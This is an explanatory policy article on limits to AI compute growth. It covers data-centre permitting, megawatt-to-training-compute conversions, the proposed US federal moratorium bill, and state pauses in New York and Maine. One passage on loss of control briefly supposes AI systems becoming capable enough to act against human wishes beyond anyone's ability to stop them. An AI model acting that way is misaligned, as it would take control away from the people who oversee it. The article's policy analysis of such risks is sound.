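# Limits on AI compute growth and staged, decentralised data-centre expansion

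## What is being limited: chips, power, land and training runs

Limits on AI compute growth are rules that slow or cap the expansion of the computing power ("compute") used for artificial intelligence. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Some proposed limits apply to the data centres themselves. A moratorium temporarily bans new permits or construction. A capacity cap limits how much data-centre power builders may add in an area or a period, while staged approval permits one block of capacity at a time, with conditions to meet before the next. Decentralised expansion means adding capacity at many smaller sites instead of a few very large ones. Other proposals instead restrict how companies use the chips, for instance by setting a maximum size for a training run.

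These rules limit different things (permits, megawatts, chips, arithmetic operations), and a limit that looks strict in one unit can be loose in another.

### Inside an AI data centre

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings that stand near each other, share a hardware owner or operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. As a rule of thumb, it treats buildings less than 10 km apart as near each other. This is a researchers' convention, and a law that counts megawatts per site needs its own boundary, or a developer could split one campus into several applications.

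The hardware consists mostly of graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips that perform many calculations at once, or similar chips that companies such as Google design for themselves. Operators pack the chips tightly so that they can exchange data quickly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to a water circuit, which releases it outdoors. Some sites release it through evaporative towers, which use up water, while others use air-cooled chillers, which blow outside air over refrigerator coils and keep most of the water in circulation. The cooling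 plant has to be outdoors, which adds to the land a site needs. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, occupies 875 acres, and Epoch AI puts its cost at $32 billion, including the computers.

Companies use this hardware both to train AI models and to run them (inference). In training, the chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it has learned the patterns in that data. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives about 10^26 FLOP for recent frontier training runs and about 10^14 for a single reply to a user. A training run therefore takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, who would together reach a trillion replies after about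 1,000 each.

The final training run also accounts for a small part of the compute used to develop a model. Ostrovsky reports that it made up less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models.

A single data centre can run training, experiments and inference, at the same time or in turn, and outsiders often cannot tell who is using the chips or for what. Halting construction therefore limits the capacity for all three.

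### From land purchase to installed chips

Developers look for power first and land second. Distance from users matters little for chatbots. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas reaches Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a long answer takes around ten seconds to generate. Developers therefore prefer places like Texas, which have plentiful natural gas and fewer regulatory hurdles. An ordinary private land purchase needs no public consent in the United States or England, so the first public decision is about how the land is used.

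In the United States, local government makes that decision. If the zoning already allows data centres, planning staff check the site plan and approve it. If it does not, the city council or county board votes on a rezoning or a special permit, usually after a planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation. Counties in Texas have almost no zoning powers, so a project outside city limits there can skip this step. In England, a new data centre needs planning permission from the local planning authority, normally the district, borough or unitary council. An applicant who is refused can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, a national agency, and the housing secretary can take over an important case. Ministers can also move a nationally significant data centre into the separate regime for major infrastructure, where a secretary of state decides instead of the council.

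Developers often apply for a grid connection in parallel. An American developer applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. In much of the country a regional grid operator, such as PJM in the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, studies the effect on the wider network. The state's public utility commission approves the rates and terms, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates transmission between states. In England a developer would normally apply to the regional distribution network operator for a 20-megawatt site, and to National Grid, which owns the high-voltage lines, for a site of several hundred megawatts. The National Energy System Operator, a public body, manages the queue for transmission capacity under the supervision of Ofgem, the energy regulator.

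Getting power is the step that has held developers up. The International Energy Agency (IEA) has found that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centres, as Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Many companies have responded by generating their own electricity on site, typically with gas turbines. Ostrovsky cites a 140-megawatt data centre that Elon Musk's xAI brought online in 122 days with rapidly built turbines.

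Turbines and backup generators need environmental permits. In the United States, state environmental agencies, or in some places county or regional air authorities, issue air permits under the federal Clean Air Act, and the Environmental Protection Agency supervises. The act imposes heavier permitting requirements on any facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI calculates that diesel generators for a gigawatt-scale site could reach that threshold within hours, which effectively limits diesel to emergencies. Epoch AI also reports that xAI may have deployed gas turbines before it had permits for them. State agencies also issue most water-discharge permits. In England, the Environment Agency permits large generators and licenses anyone who draws substantial amounts of water from rivers or the ground.

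The last step in permitting is building inspection, done by the city or county building department in the United States and by council or approved private inspectors in England. The operator then installs the chips, and no public body in either country has to approve the installation as such. The US Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips to certain countries, but a company that installs them in Ohio needs no licence. Permitting therefore covers land use, wires, air, water and building safety, but no official has to ask at any step what the computers will compute. The largest projects complete the whole process, including construction, in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

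### Converting megawatts into training runs

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Both measure the rate at which a site can draw electricity, not the amount it uses over a year. Planning rules generally state a data centre's size in megawatts, while rules on AI models use FLOP, so comparing them requires a conversion.

US Senator Bernie Sanders's moratorium bill uses a figure of 20 MW in its definition of an AI data centre. That much power could supply about 16,500 average American households, at the 29 kilowatt-hours a day that Ostrovsky gives for each. The owner of a 20 MW site could fill it with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GPUs, in the GB200 version used in 72-chip racks. Nvidia rates each GPU at up to 1.2 kilowatts and about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision, a compact number format now common in training.

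The chips are only part of the load. Servers, networking, cooling and losses take more than half, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to get the power of the whole facility. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Power per chip, with its share of everything else: 1.2 kW × 2.5 = 3 kW.
- Chips on the site: 20,000 kW ÷ 3 kW ≈ 6,700.
- Speed on paper: 6,700 × 5 × 10^15 ≈ 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
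- Speed in practice, if the chips reach a third of their rating: about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
- Time for 10^26 FLOP: about 9 million seconds, or 104 days.

The assumption of a third allows for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory and from each other. Both it and the multiplier are round figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the overhead at roughly a factor of two, which would give 8,300 chips and 83 days. With 16-bit numbers, the chips run at half the speed, and the 104 days become about seven months.

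A 20 MW site is small by the industry's standards, but it could complete a final training run of 10^26 FLOP in a few months if none of its capacity went to the experiments that come before it. Larger models would take impractically long. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which would take this site about 17 months. The compute used for frontier training runs has been growing about fivefold a year.

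The answer also depends on the age of the chips. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts and is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A 20 MW site could hold about 11,400 of them and would need 154 days for the same run. Replacing them with Blackwell chips raises the site's compute by almost half without using more power, so a cap in megawatts allows more compute with each generation of hardware.

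Rules in megawatts can also be ambiguous about whether they cover power for the computers alone (IT power) or for the whole facility. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) converts IT power to facility power by multiplying by 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. A site with 20 MW of IT power therefore draws 24 to 28 MW in total at its peak, so a law with a 20 MW threshold has to specify whether the threshold applies to IT power or facility power.

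### Present scale and growth

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. This is an upper limit, since it assumes that every chip is installed and running at full power. 30 GW is about 5% of average power generation capacity in the United States and about 90% in the United Kingdom, which partly explains where data centres are built. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

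Epoch AI adds up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same rated speed. It finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold a year. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, arrives in volume.

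Growth in rated speed understates the growth in what the hardware can do for users. Serving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold while compute grew 2.6-fold.

Single sites are growing at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Capacity rises faster because newer chips do more with each megawatt. Which data centre is largest therefore depends on the unit. In November 2026, Amazon's site for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most IT power, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, had less power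 (about 946 MW) but more computing capacity. Epoch AI projected that it would have the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s from July 2026. If all of them worked on one training run at the same third of their rated speed, they would finish 10^26 FLOP in under two days.

Nearly all of these numbers come from one institute, Epoch AI, which infers many of them from cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It reports that its power estimate for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The growth rates are probably more reliable than the figures for any one site.

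Forecasts differ much more than measurements do. Ostrovsky extrapolates the present trend to 100 GW for AI data centres in the United States alone by the end of the decade. Morales reports an IEA forecast that demand from AI data centres worldwide will double by 2030, with 93 large sites at a projected capacity of around 50 GW. The two forecasts do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them is wide. This matters because the effect of any cap depends on how fast capacity would otherwise grow, so a cap that would halve growth under Ostrovsky's projection might hardly constrain it under the IEA's.

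### Where a limit can apply

Lawmakers can intervene at several stages, from undeveloped land to the finished model. Two of the terms in the table concern models rather than buildings. A training compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which the law regulates or forbids a training run. A research compute cap limits the share of a company's compute that it may use to make AI more capable.

| Point of control | What a limit measures | What can still grow under it |
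|---|---|---|
| Construction | Permits, buildings, acres | Compute in existing buildings, as owners replace old chips |
| Power | Megawatts, for the computers or the whole site | Compute per megawatt, as chips improve |
| Chips | Number of chips, or H100-equivalents | Results from each chip, through better methods |
| Training run | Total FLOP in one run | Experiments, smaller runs and inference |
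| Use of compute | Share of chip time that goes to research | Total compute, and services for users |

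## The case for a national halt until AI laws are passed

Some politicians and campaigners in the United States want to halt construction of AI data centres nationwide until Congress passes laws to protect the public. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, endorsed the idea in December 2025. He was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). He cited AI's effects on employment and children's development, and did not mention the climate.

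On 25 March 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. In his office's press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders argued that "Congress is way behind where it should be" in understanding AI, and that "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the future of the economy and of democracy. Ocasio-Cortez listed harms that had already happened: government surveillance aided by AI companies, sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children, and higher electricity bills near data centres. She blamed them on the absence of federal AI law, and said expansion should stop until a framework exists to deal with "the existential harm AI poses to our society".

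### What the bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any site that meets either of its two tests for an AI data centre. A site meets the first if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. A site meets the second, regardless of what its computers are used for, if its rated capacity or peak load is above 20 MW and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or has liquid cooling for individual components.

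An inspector could check the second test by measuring the site's power draw and looking at its cooling system. Racks of current AI chips draw several times the 20-kilowatt minimum, so almost any large site built for them would meet the test. Some large sites unrelated to AI would also meet it, such as a liquid-cooled scientific supercomputer or a Bitcoin mine that submerges its machines in coolant. The bill counts all the buildings and equipment on a site, which suggests that the 20 MW refers to the whole facility. At Epoch AI's ratios, that leaves roughly 14 to 17 MW for the computers.

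A developer could not avoid the halt by splitting one campus into several applications, because the bill adds together contiguous, adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites under common control. "Otherwise connected" is vague, and a court could read it to include distant sites that share only a fibre-optic link. That would matter if companies turned to distributed training, in which one model is trained across several sites.

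From the day the bill is enacted, construction and upgrading of these sites "may not commence or proceed". The word "proceed" means builders would also have to stop work on half-finished projects. The ban on upgrades closes the biggest gap in an ordinary construction freeze, which would let owners keep adding compute by replacing old chips. But the bill does not define an upgrade, so it is unclear whether an operator could replace a failed chip with a newer model. A plain-language summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), describes a halt on building or upgrading "all new AI data center projects". That sounds narrower than the bill, which also names existing data centres.

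The halt would last until Congress enacts one or more laws that ensure the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, checking that they are safe and effective and do not threaten families' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the gains from AI and robotics. This includes policies to prevent job displacement and some way of sharing AI companies' wealth with the public.
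- Data centres built or upgraded afterwards do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no government subsidy, and they create union jobs with prevailing wages and apprenticeships.
- Communities that a data centre would affect have the power to approve or reject it.

Even after Congress had done all this, the halt would continue until one of the new laws expressly ended it. This clause keeps the decision with Congress. Without it, a developer could argue in court that some collection of statutes already met the conditions.

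During and after the halt, the Energy Department would publish a quarterly report with an entry for each AI data centre. Each entry would have to include water and energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, wages, the number of temporary and permanent jobs, financing, and any agreements with utilities or governments. The secretary could issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance, though the bill sets no fine for building in defiance of the halt. Each entry must also include a certification that the site has used no federal, state or local subsidies, which looks like a drafting problem because many existing data centres could not truthfully give one. The bill does not require entries to include the number of chips at a site or the models that companies train there.

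### The export ban

The bill's last section directs the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for use in AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, in any country without laws "comparable" to those that would lift the halt. The ban also covers resale between foreign countries and transfers within a country. Sanders's office says this would stop "a global race" to eliminate jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet.

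The export ban would start on the day of enactment. To be exempt, a country would need pre-release approval of AI products, policies against job displacement, and local vetoes and union labour rules for data centres, or measures that a Commerce Department official accepted as comparable. The United States would not meet these requirements on that day, since the halt is meant to last until Congress passes such laws, and it is hard to think of another country that would. In practice, the ban would begin as a near-worldwide embargo on American AI hardware. It would also outlast the domestic halt, because construction could resume in the United States once Congress had passed its own laws, while exports would reopen one country at a time.

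### The House version and the bill's prospects

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has the same binding provisions as the Senate bill and nearly identical findings. It repeats the Senate bill's figure of $826.6 billion for Elon Musk's net worth "as of the date of introduction", although that figure was three months old by then. The House referred the bill, which had nine original cosponsors, to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Foreign Affairs Committee. The Senate sent its version to the Commerce committee in March, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a legislation-tracking page, lists no action since.

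Most lawmakers of both parties rejected a moratorium when the sponsors announced it, as Daly (2026) reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Some, like Democratic senator John Fetterman, argued that it would give China the lead in AI. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told union leaders in July that his caucus wanted data centres to pay their fair share but had "not said, 'Don't build data centers.'"

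The midterm elections in November 2026 improved the bill's chances in the House. Democrats won both chambers, and *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that voters chose some form of restriction in all but one of 41 local and state ballot measures on data centres. Two weeks later a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026). The group included Jim McGovern, an original cosponsor and the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which bills reach the House floor. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, also supports a moratorium in some circumstances. If both men become chairs in January, as seems likely, two committees that could stall the bill will be led by people sympathetic to it.

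The moratorium bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then the signature of President Trump, who wants more data centres. Congress has meanwhile moved in the opposite direction. On 1 December the House voted 249 to 176 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which the Senate had already passed. The act speeds up permits for power plants, pipelines and transmission lines. In *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines* (2026), Oil & Gas Watch expects it to speed up data-centre construction as well. Both versions of the moratorium bill lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks a similar bill will probably follow, but told Edwards that its support was hard to predict.

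### Construction as leverage

Sanders mostly argues for the halt as a way to gain time. In a Senate speech that E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers not so much Congress* reports, he said that slowing AI down would "give democracy a chance to catch up". The design of the bill goes further, because it withholds something that AI companies want until Congress has regulated them. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

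1. AI is advancing faster than Congress passes laws about it.
2. New AI capacity needs large buildings, which take months or years to put up and are hard to hide, so a government can stop them.
3. AI companies want to build badly enough to accept regulation in return for permission to resume.
4. A halt would therefore give legislators both time and bargaining power.

The growth figures support the first premise. At the present rate, the AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter grows about sixfold over one two-year Congress. But Congress can act quickly when enough members agree. The nearly 500-page BAAJA passed both chambers within about three months of its introduction in September, while the moratorium bill had been in committee since March. Congress seems to have lacked agreement on AI more than time. A pause that only gave it more time might end with no AI laws, so the case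 for a halt depends more on the bargaining power than on the extra time.

The second premise is strong for buildings, since large campuses are visible from space and take more than a few months to complete. It is weaker for the equipment inside them. An operator can swap chips without anyone outside noticing, so enforcing the ban on upgrades would depend on the Energy Department's inspections. Smaller projects can also be built quickly. xAI's turbine-powered site was running after about four months, less time than Congress would normally need to pass a moratorium.

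The third premise is the hardest to judge. A company with a half-built campus that will cost tens of billions of dollars would certainly want the halt to end. Disputes over electricity bills provide some evidence that pressure produces concessions. In March 2026 Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others promised the White House that they would build or buy new power for their data centres and pay for the infrastructure. BAAJA would direct federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and grid upgrades. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the bill, that data centres could pay about $55 billion towards transmission over a decade, about $35 billion more than under current policy.

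Legislators and the White House won these concessions without stopping any construction, so public anger alone may be enough to win concessions on utility bills. I know of no comparable concession by the industry on the more ambitious conditions, such as federal approval of AI products before release. Companies facing a halt would also find it easier to lobby for a one-line repeal than to accept those conditions.

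Pallone is the most open about using construction as leverage, but he would legislate first. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) describes his plan for laws on pollution, siting and electricity rates, with the threat of a halt if that fails. "The possibility of a moratorium out there is certainly real," he said. He contrasted this with New York, which paused new permits while officials worked on rules, but said that he and New York were "kind of both saying the same thing".

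Pallone's sequence avoids a difficulty in the Sanders plan. A Congress with enough votes to impose the halt over industry opposition, and with a president willing to sign it, could probably also pass at least some of the AI laws directly. A defender of the halt could answer that members who disagree about the details of AI regulation may still agree to stop building while they work them out. That is plausible, since a halt needs only a few pages and the regulation might need hundreds. But companies will take Pallone's threat seriously only if they believe Congress would carry it out, which would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto while Trump is in office.

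### Whether the halt would ever end

Some of the conditions for lifting the halt may be impossible to meet. The bill quotes Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicting that AI will eliminate "literally half of all white-collar jobs in the U.S." within a decade. If he is even partly right, no law can ensure that AI displaces no workers. It would also be difficult to guarantee that a new data centre never raises anyone's electricity bill, because prices also depend on fuel, weather and other customers' demand.

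The bill's condition on jobs is looser than those on electricity bills and the environment, which describe outcomes. It requires laws that put preventive "policies in place", and Congress could meet that with a retraining programme or a tax on automation even if people went on losing their jobs. None of the conditions could stop a later Congress from repealing the act.

The sponsors did not address this objection when they announced the bill, but Sanders's office called the halt a "reasonable pause", and Ocasio-Cortez said it should last until there is an adequate framework. Both descriptions suggest that the sponsors expect Congress to decide when the safeguards are good enough, rather than wait for proof that every harm has stopped.

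That answer deals with the wording but leaves a political problem. If Congress does nothing now, opponents of AI regulation get their way. During a halt, inaction would instead favour opponents of data centres, and 41 senators or a president's veto could be enough to keep construction frozen. The halt would push AI companies towards a deal, but people who never want building to resume would no longer have any reason to agree to one.

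### AI Now's time-limited version

In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, recommends a "time-bound" national moratorium on approving and building data centres, but does not say how long it should last. The page cites the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill as a strong example, although that bill has no end date.

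AI Now argues for a federal halt partly because towns acting alone have limited power over the harm from data centres, which it calls a collective action problem. A data centre in one town can raise bills across a utility's whole service area, and a developer who meets resistance can go to a neighbouring district with weaker rules. AI Now cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affected the same air and water.

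The proposal also differs from the Sanders bill in who would write the permanent rules. The bill leaves them to Congress, while AI Now wants the halt to give states, local governments and public utility commissions time to pass their own. AI Now also recommends a clause against preemption (a higher level of government overriding a lower one's rules) so that states and towns could go further than any federal standard. The Sanders bill has no such clause, though its condition on community approval has a similar aim.

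An end date removes the risk of a permanent freeze, but it also reduces the pressure on companies. A company that expects construction to resume in, say, two years may prefer to wait, since its existing data centres would keep earning money, possibly at higher prices if customers could not find capacity elsewhere. AI Now's version suits legislators who mainly need time to write rules, while the open-ended halt would put more pressure on an industry that is blocking those rules.

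### Loss of control and the other reasons for a halt

Supporters of a halt want it for different reasons and would end it on different terms. Food & Water Watch, the advocacy group that organised much of the early support, asks people on its campaign page *Congress* to back the Sanders bill because of electricity costs, water use and the climate. In November 2026, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium. His spokesperson gave a single condition for lifting it, a guarantee that rates would not rise, according to a Washington Examiner story that appears on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page.

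Another group mainly fears loss of control, in which AI systems could become capable enough to act against human wishes and no one could stop them. The bill's findings quote two of this group's public statements. The March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The other statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until the public strongly supports it and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely.

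| Who | Main concerns | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Safety, jobs, corporate power, bills, environment | Federal laws on all of these, one of which expressly ends the halt |
| AI Now Institute | Harm from data centres, and developers moving to weaker districts | The end of a set period |
| Food & Water Watch | Bills, water, climate | Comprehensive rules to protect people and the environment |
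| Hawley | Electricity rates | A guarantee of no rate increases |
| Supporters of a superintelligence ban | Loss of control | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

The sponsors share some of the fear about control. Their findings include an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. But both public statements are about the development of dangerous models, and the bill would let companies keep training them in their existing data centres. The largest of these could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in days. The pre-release review would begin only after Congress passed another law, and it might not cover a model that a company used only internally. Someone worried about control would also want to know which companies are training which models and on how many chips, but the Energy Department's reports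 would not include that.

The bill also sets many conditions that are unrelated to controlling AI. A data centre with union workers and no effect on local utility bills could still train a model that nobody can control. Even if researchers solved the control problem, the halt would continue until Congress had dealt with wages, subsidies and the climate.

The coalition's range of concerns makes it larger but could also split it during bargaining. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) quotes the economist Matt Hasan, who distinguishes people who want data centres to be accountable from people prepared to stop construction nationally. He thinks developers should pay the extra costs they cause, and calls a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response". AI companies could afford to give the first group much of what it wants. If Congress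 guaranteed stable electricity rates, that would meet Hawley's stated condition but leave the people most worried about loss of control with fewer allies and no new rules on AI.

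## The case for state and local pauses

States, counties and towns have adopted pauses while the national moratorium bill remains in committee. New York stopped processing some state permits for large data centres in July 2026, and a Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium the same month. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) reports that legislators in at least a dozen other states had introduced moratorium proposals by June.

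Supporters argue that the places that host data centres should be able to pause approvals while they write rules. A town can set conditions on noise or water most easily before it grants a permit, because the developer still needs its approval. Once the data centre is built, the town has lost most of its bargaining power and will live with the result for decades. A year's delay is minor by comparison, if the town uses the year well.

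### Bills, water, noise, land and consent

When she signed New York's pause, Democratic governor Kathy Hochul said that progress should not bring "a higher utility bill, deleted water supply, or noise pollution", as King (2026) reported in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*. The day before, in a letter on Food & Water Watch's website (2026), campaign groups had urged her to sign a stricter bill. They gave similar reasons and also cited grid reliability, fossil-fuel pollution and loss of land.

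None of these reasons depends on what AI can do. A 60-megawatt data centre that stored holiday photos could use as much power, and make as much noise with its cooling fans, as one that trained AI models. Someone who supports a pause only because of these concerns should be satisfied once a developer has addressed them, whatever the computers are for.

Local consent is a separate reason for a pause, because residents can hardly consent to a project they know nothing about. The AI Now Institute reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that stops officials from telling the public about a deal. A pause gives residents time to find out who wants to build and on what terms.

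Noise and lost farmland mostly affect a data centre's neighbours, while higher electricity bills also affect people much further away. Noise is therefore a reason to let a town refuse a project, and higher bills are a reason to let the state refuse one that the town wants.

### New York's executive order

Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on 14 July 2026, which requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing certain permits for building or expanding data centres that use, or could use, 50 MW or more. *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that these are discretionary permits, which officials can refuse on their merits. They may include wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits.

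The order does not restrict local permits, so a large project that needs only a town's approval could go ahead. This might include a project on already developed land with mains water and grid power.

Whether the order applies to a project also depends on its paperwork. The department can keep processing any application it had declared complete by 14 July, but it has to hold the rest. Two similar projects could be treated differently because one application was declared complete a week earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine lists this among the order's unsettled legal questions, along with whether a governor can suspend permits this way.

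*Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), a summary by another law firm, DLA Piper, reports that the order defines data centers to include almost any building full of servers or telecommunications equipment, whether or not it runs AI. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that New York set up to give universities their own AI computing, which suggests that fear of AI did not motivate the order.

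The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, finishes a generic environmental impact statement. This study covers a whole class of projects instead of a single site, and it has to address energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise and any disproportionate effects on disadvantaged communities. Under the state's environmental review law, a later project that meets the statement's conditions may not need its own full study, so the pause could eventually speed up some approvals.

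Hochul has said the process will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out. The order also sets several other tasks:

- Within 60 days, the state's economic development agency had to produce a framework to help towns negotiate with developers over local hiring, wages, infrastructure and community funds.
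- Within the same 60 days, the Department of Public Service had to set up a working group on grid connections and who pays for them.
- The department must hold a technical conference on large electricity users by 31 December 2026 and publish a white paper with a full proposal by 12 February 2027.
- It must also consider ways to protect other customers from the cost of power lines and plants built for data centres that never open. Data centres might have to pay upfront or contribute to an insurance pool.

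The pause ends when the study is finished, even if no new law is in force by then. Hochul plans to seek legislation on tax breaks and grid costs in the 2027 session, which runs from January to June. If the study finishes first, or the legislature rejects her proposals, the state could resume permitting with few new rules in place. The Sanders bill carries the opposite risk, that its halt could continue after it is no longer needed.

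By May 2026, data centres waiting for a grid connection in New York had requested nearly 12 gigawatts, about 40% of the state's peak demand. More than 8 of those gigawatts entered the queue in 2025. Developers often file requests for projects they never build, so the amount built will probably be much lower, but officials cannot easily tell which requests are serious.

The threshold lets through some sites that matter for AI. At the rates calculated earlier for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a 49 MW site could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. Critics of the threshold have other concerns. In a statement quoted by CNHI, a newspaper group, some warn that several proposed sites fall below 50 MW and ask for stronger rules from 5 MW upwards, so that the public does not bear the costs and nuisance.

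### The stricter bill awaiting Hochul's decision

New York's legislature had already passed its own pause, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Both majorities were just above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, though the legislature very rarely overrides one.

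| | Executive order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size of site paused | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more |
| Length | Until the impact study is finished | One year |
| Projects it spares | Those with complete applications by 14 July | Those already under construction when the law takes effect |
| Lasting rules | None directly; agencies study and propose them | Electricity rates, renewable energy, labour, public hearings and payments to host communities |

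The order is looser than the bill on size but can be stricter on projects already under way. A developer who had broken ground but still needed a state permit could be blocked under the order but exempt under the bill.

The bill's lasting rules probably matter more than its one-year pause. Its renewable-energy and labour requirements would start at 5 MW, so they would cover much smaller sites than the pause would. Before a public hearing on a project, residents would receive notice of its expected energy use, water use, wastewater and public subsidies. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the sponsor's announcement, also lists new rate classes for electricity and water, which would let regulators set different rates for data centres and homes.

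Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill by early December. She often leaves contested bills until late in the year, as Hughes (2026) explains in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*. In June 2022, for example, the legislature passed a two-year moratorium on permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supply cryptocurrency mines on the same site, and she signed it in November.

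Gonzalez has continued her campaign with a tour of proposed sites and a rally on 2 December, which Dalban (2026) covered in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*. Critics warn that tighter rules would send investment to other states. Upstate United, a pro-business group, told Hochul that it opposed any moratorium.

### Maine's veto

Maine could have been the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Its legislature passed an 18-month moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it in April 2026. She objected that the bill did not exempt a project with "strong local support from its host community and region" (Tom's Hardware, *New York enacts one-year data center ban*).

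Mills was using local consent, one of the main arguments for a pause, as an argument against one. If a town should be free to refuse a data centre, it should presumably be free to accept one too. Supporters of a statewide pause can answer that a willing town is consenting on behalf of people who have no say, such as the utility's other customers. That answer works for bills and the grid, but it is much weaker for noise and land, because those harms fall on the town that agreed.

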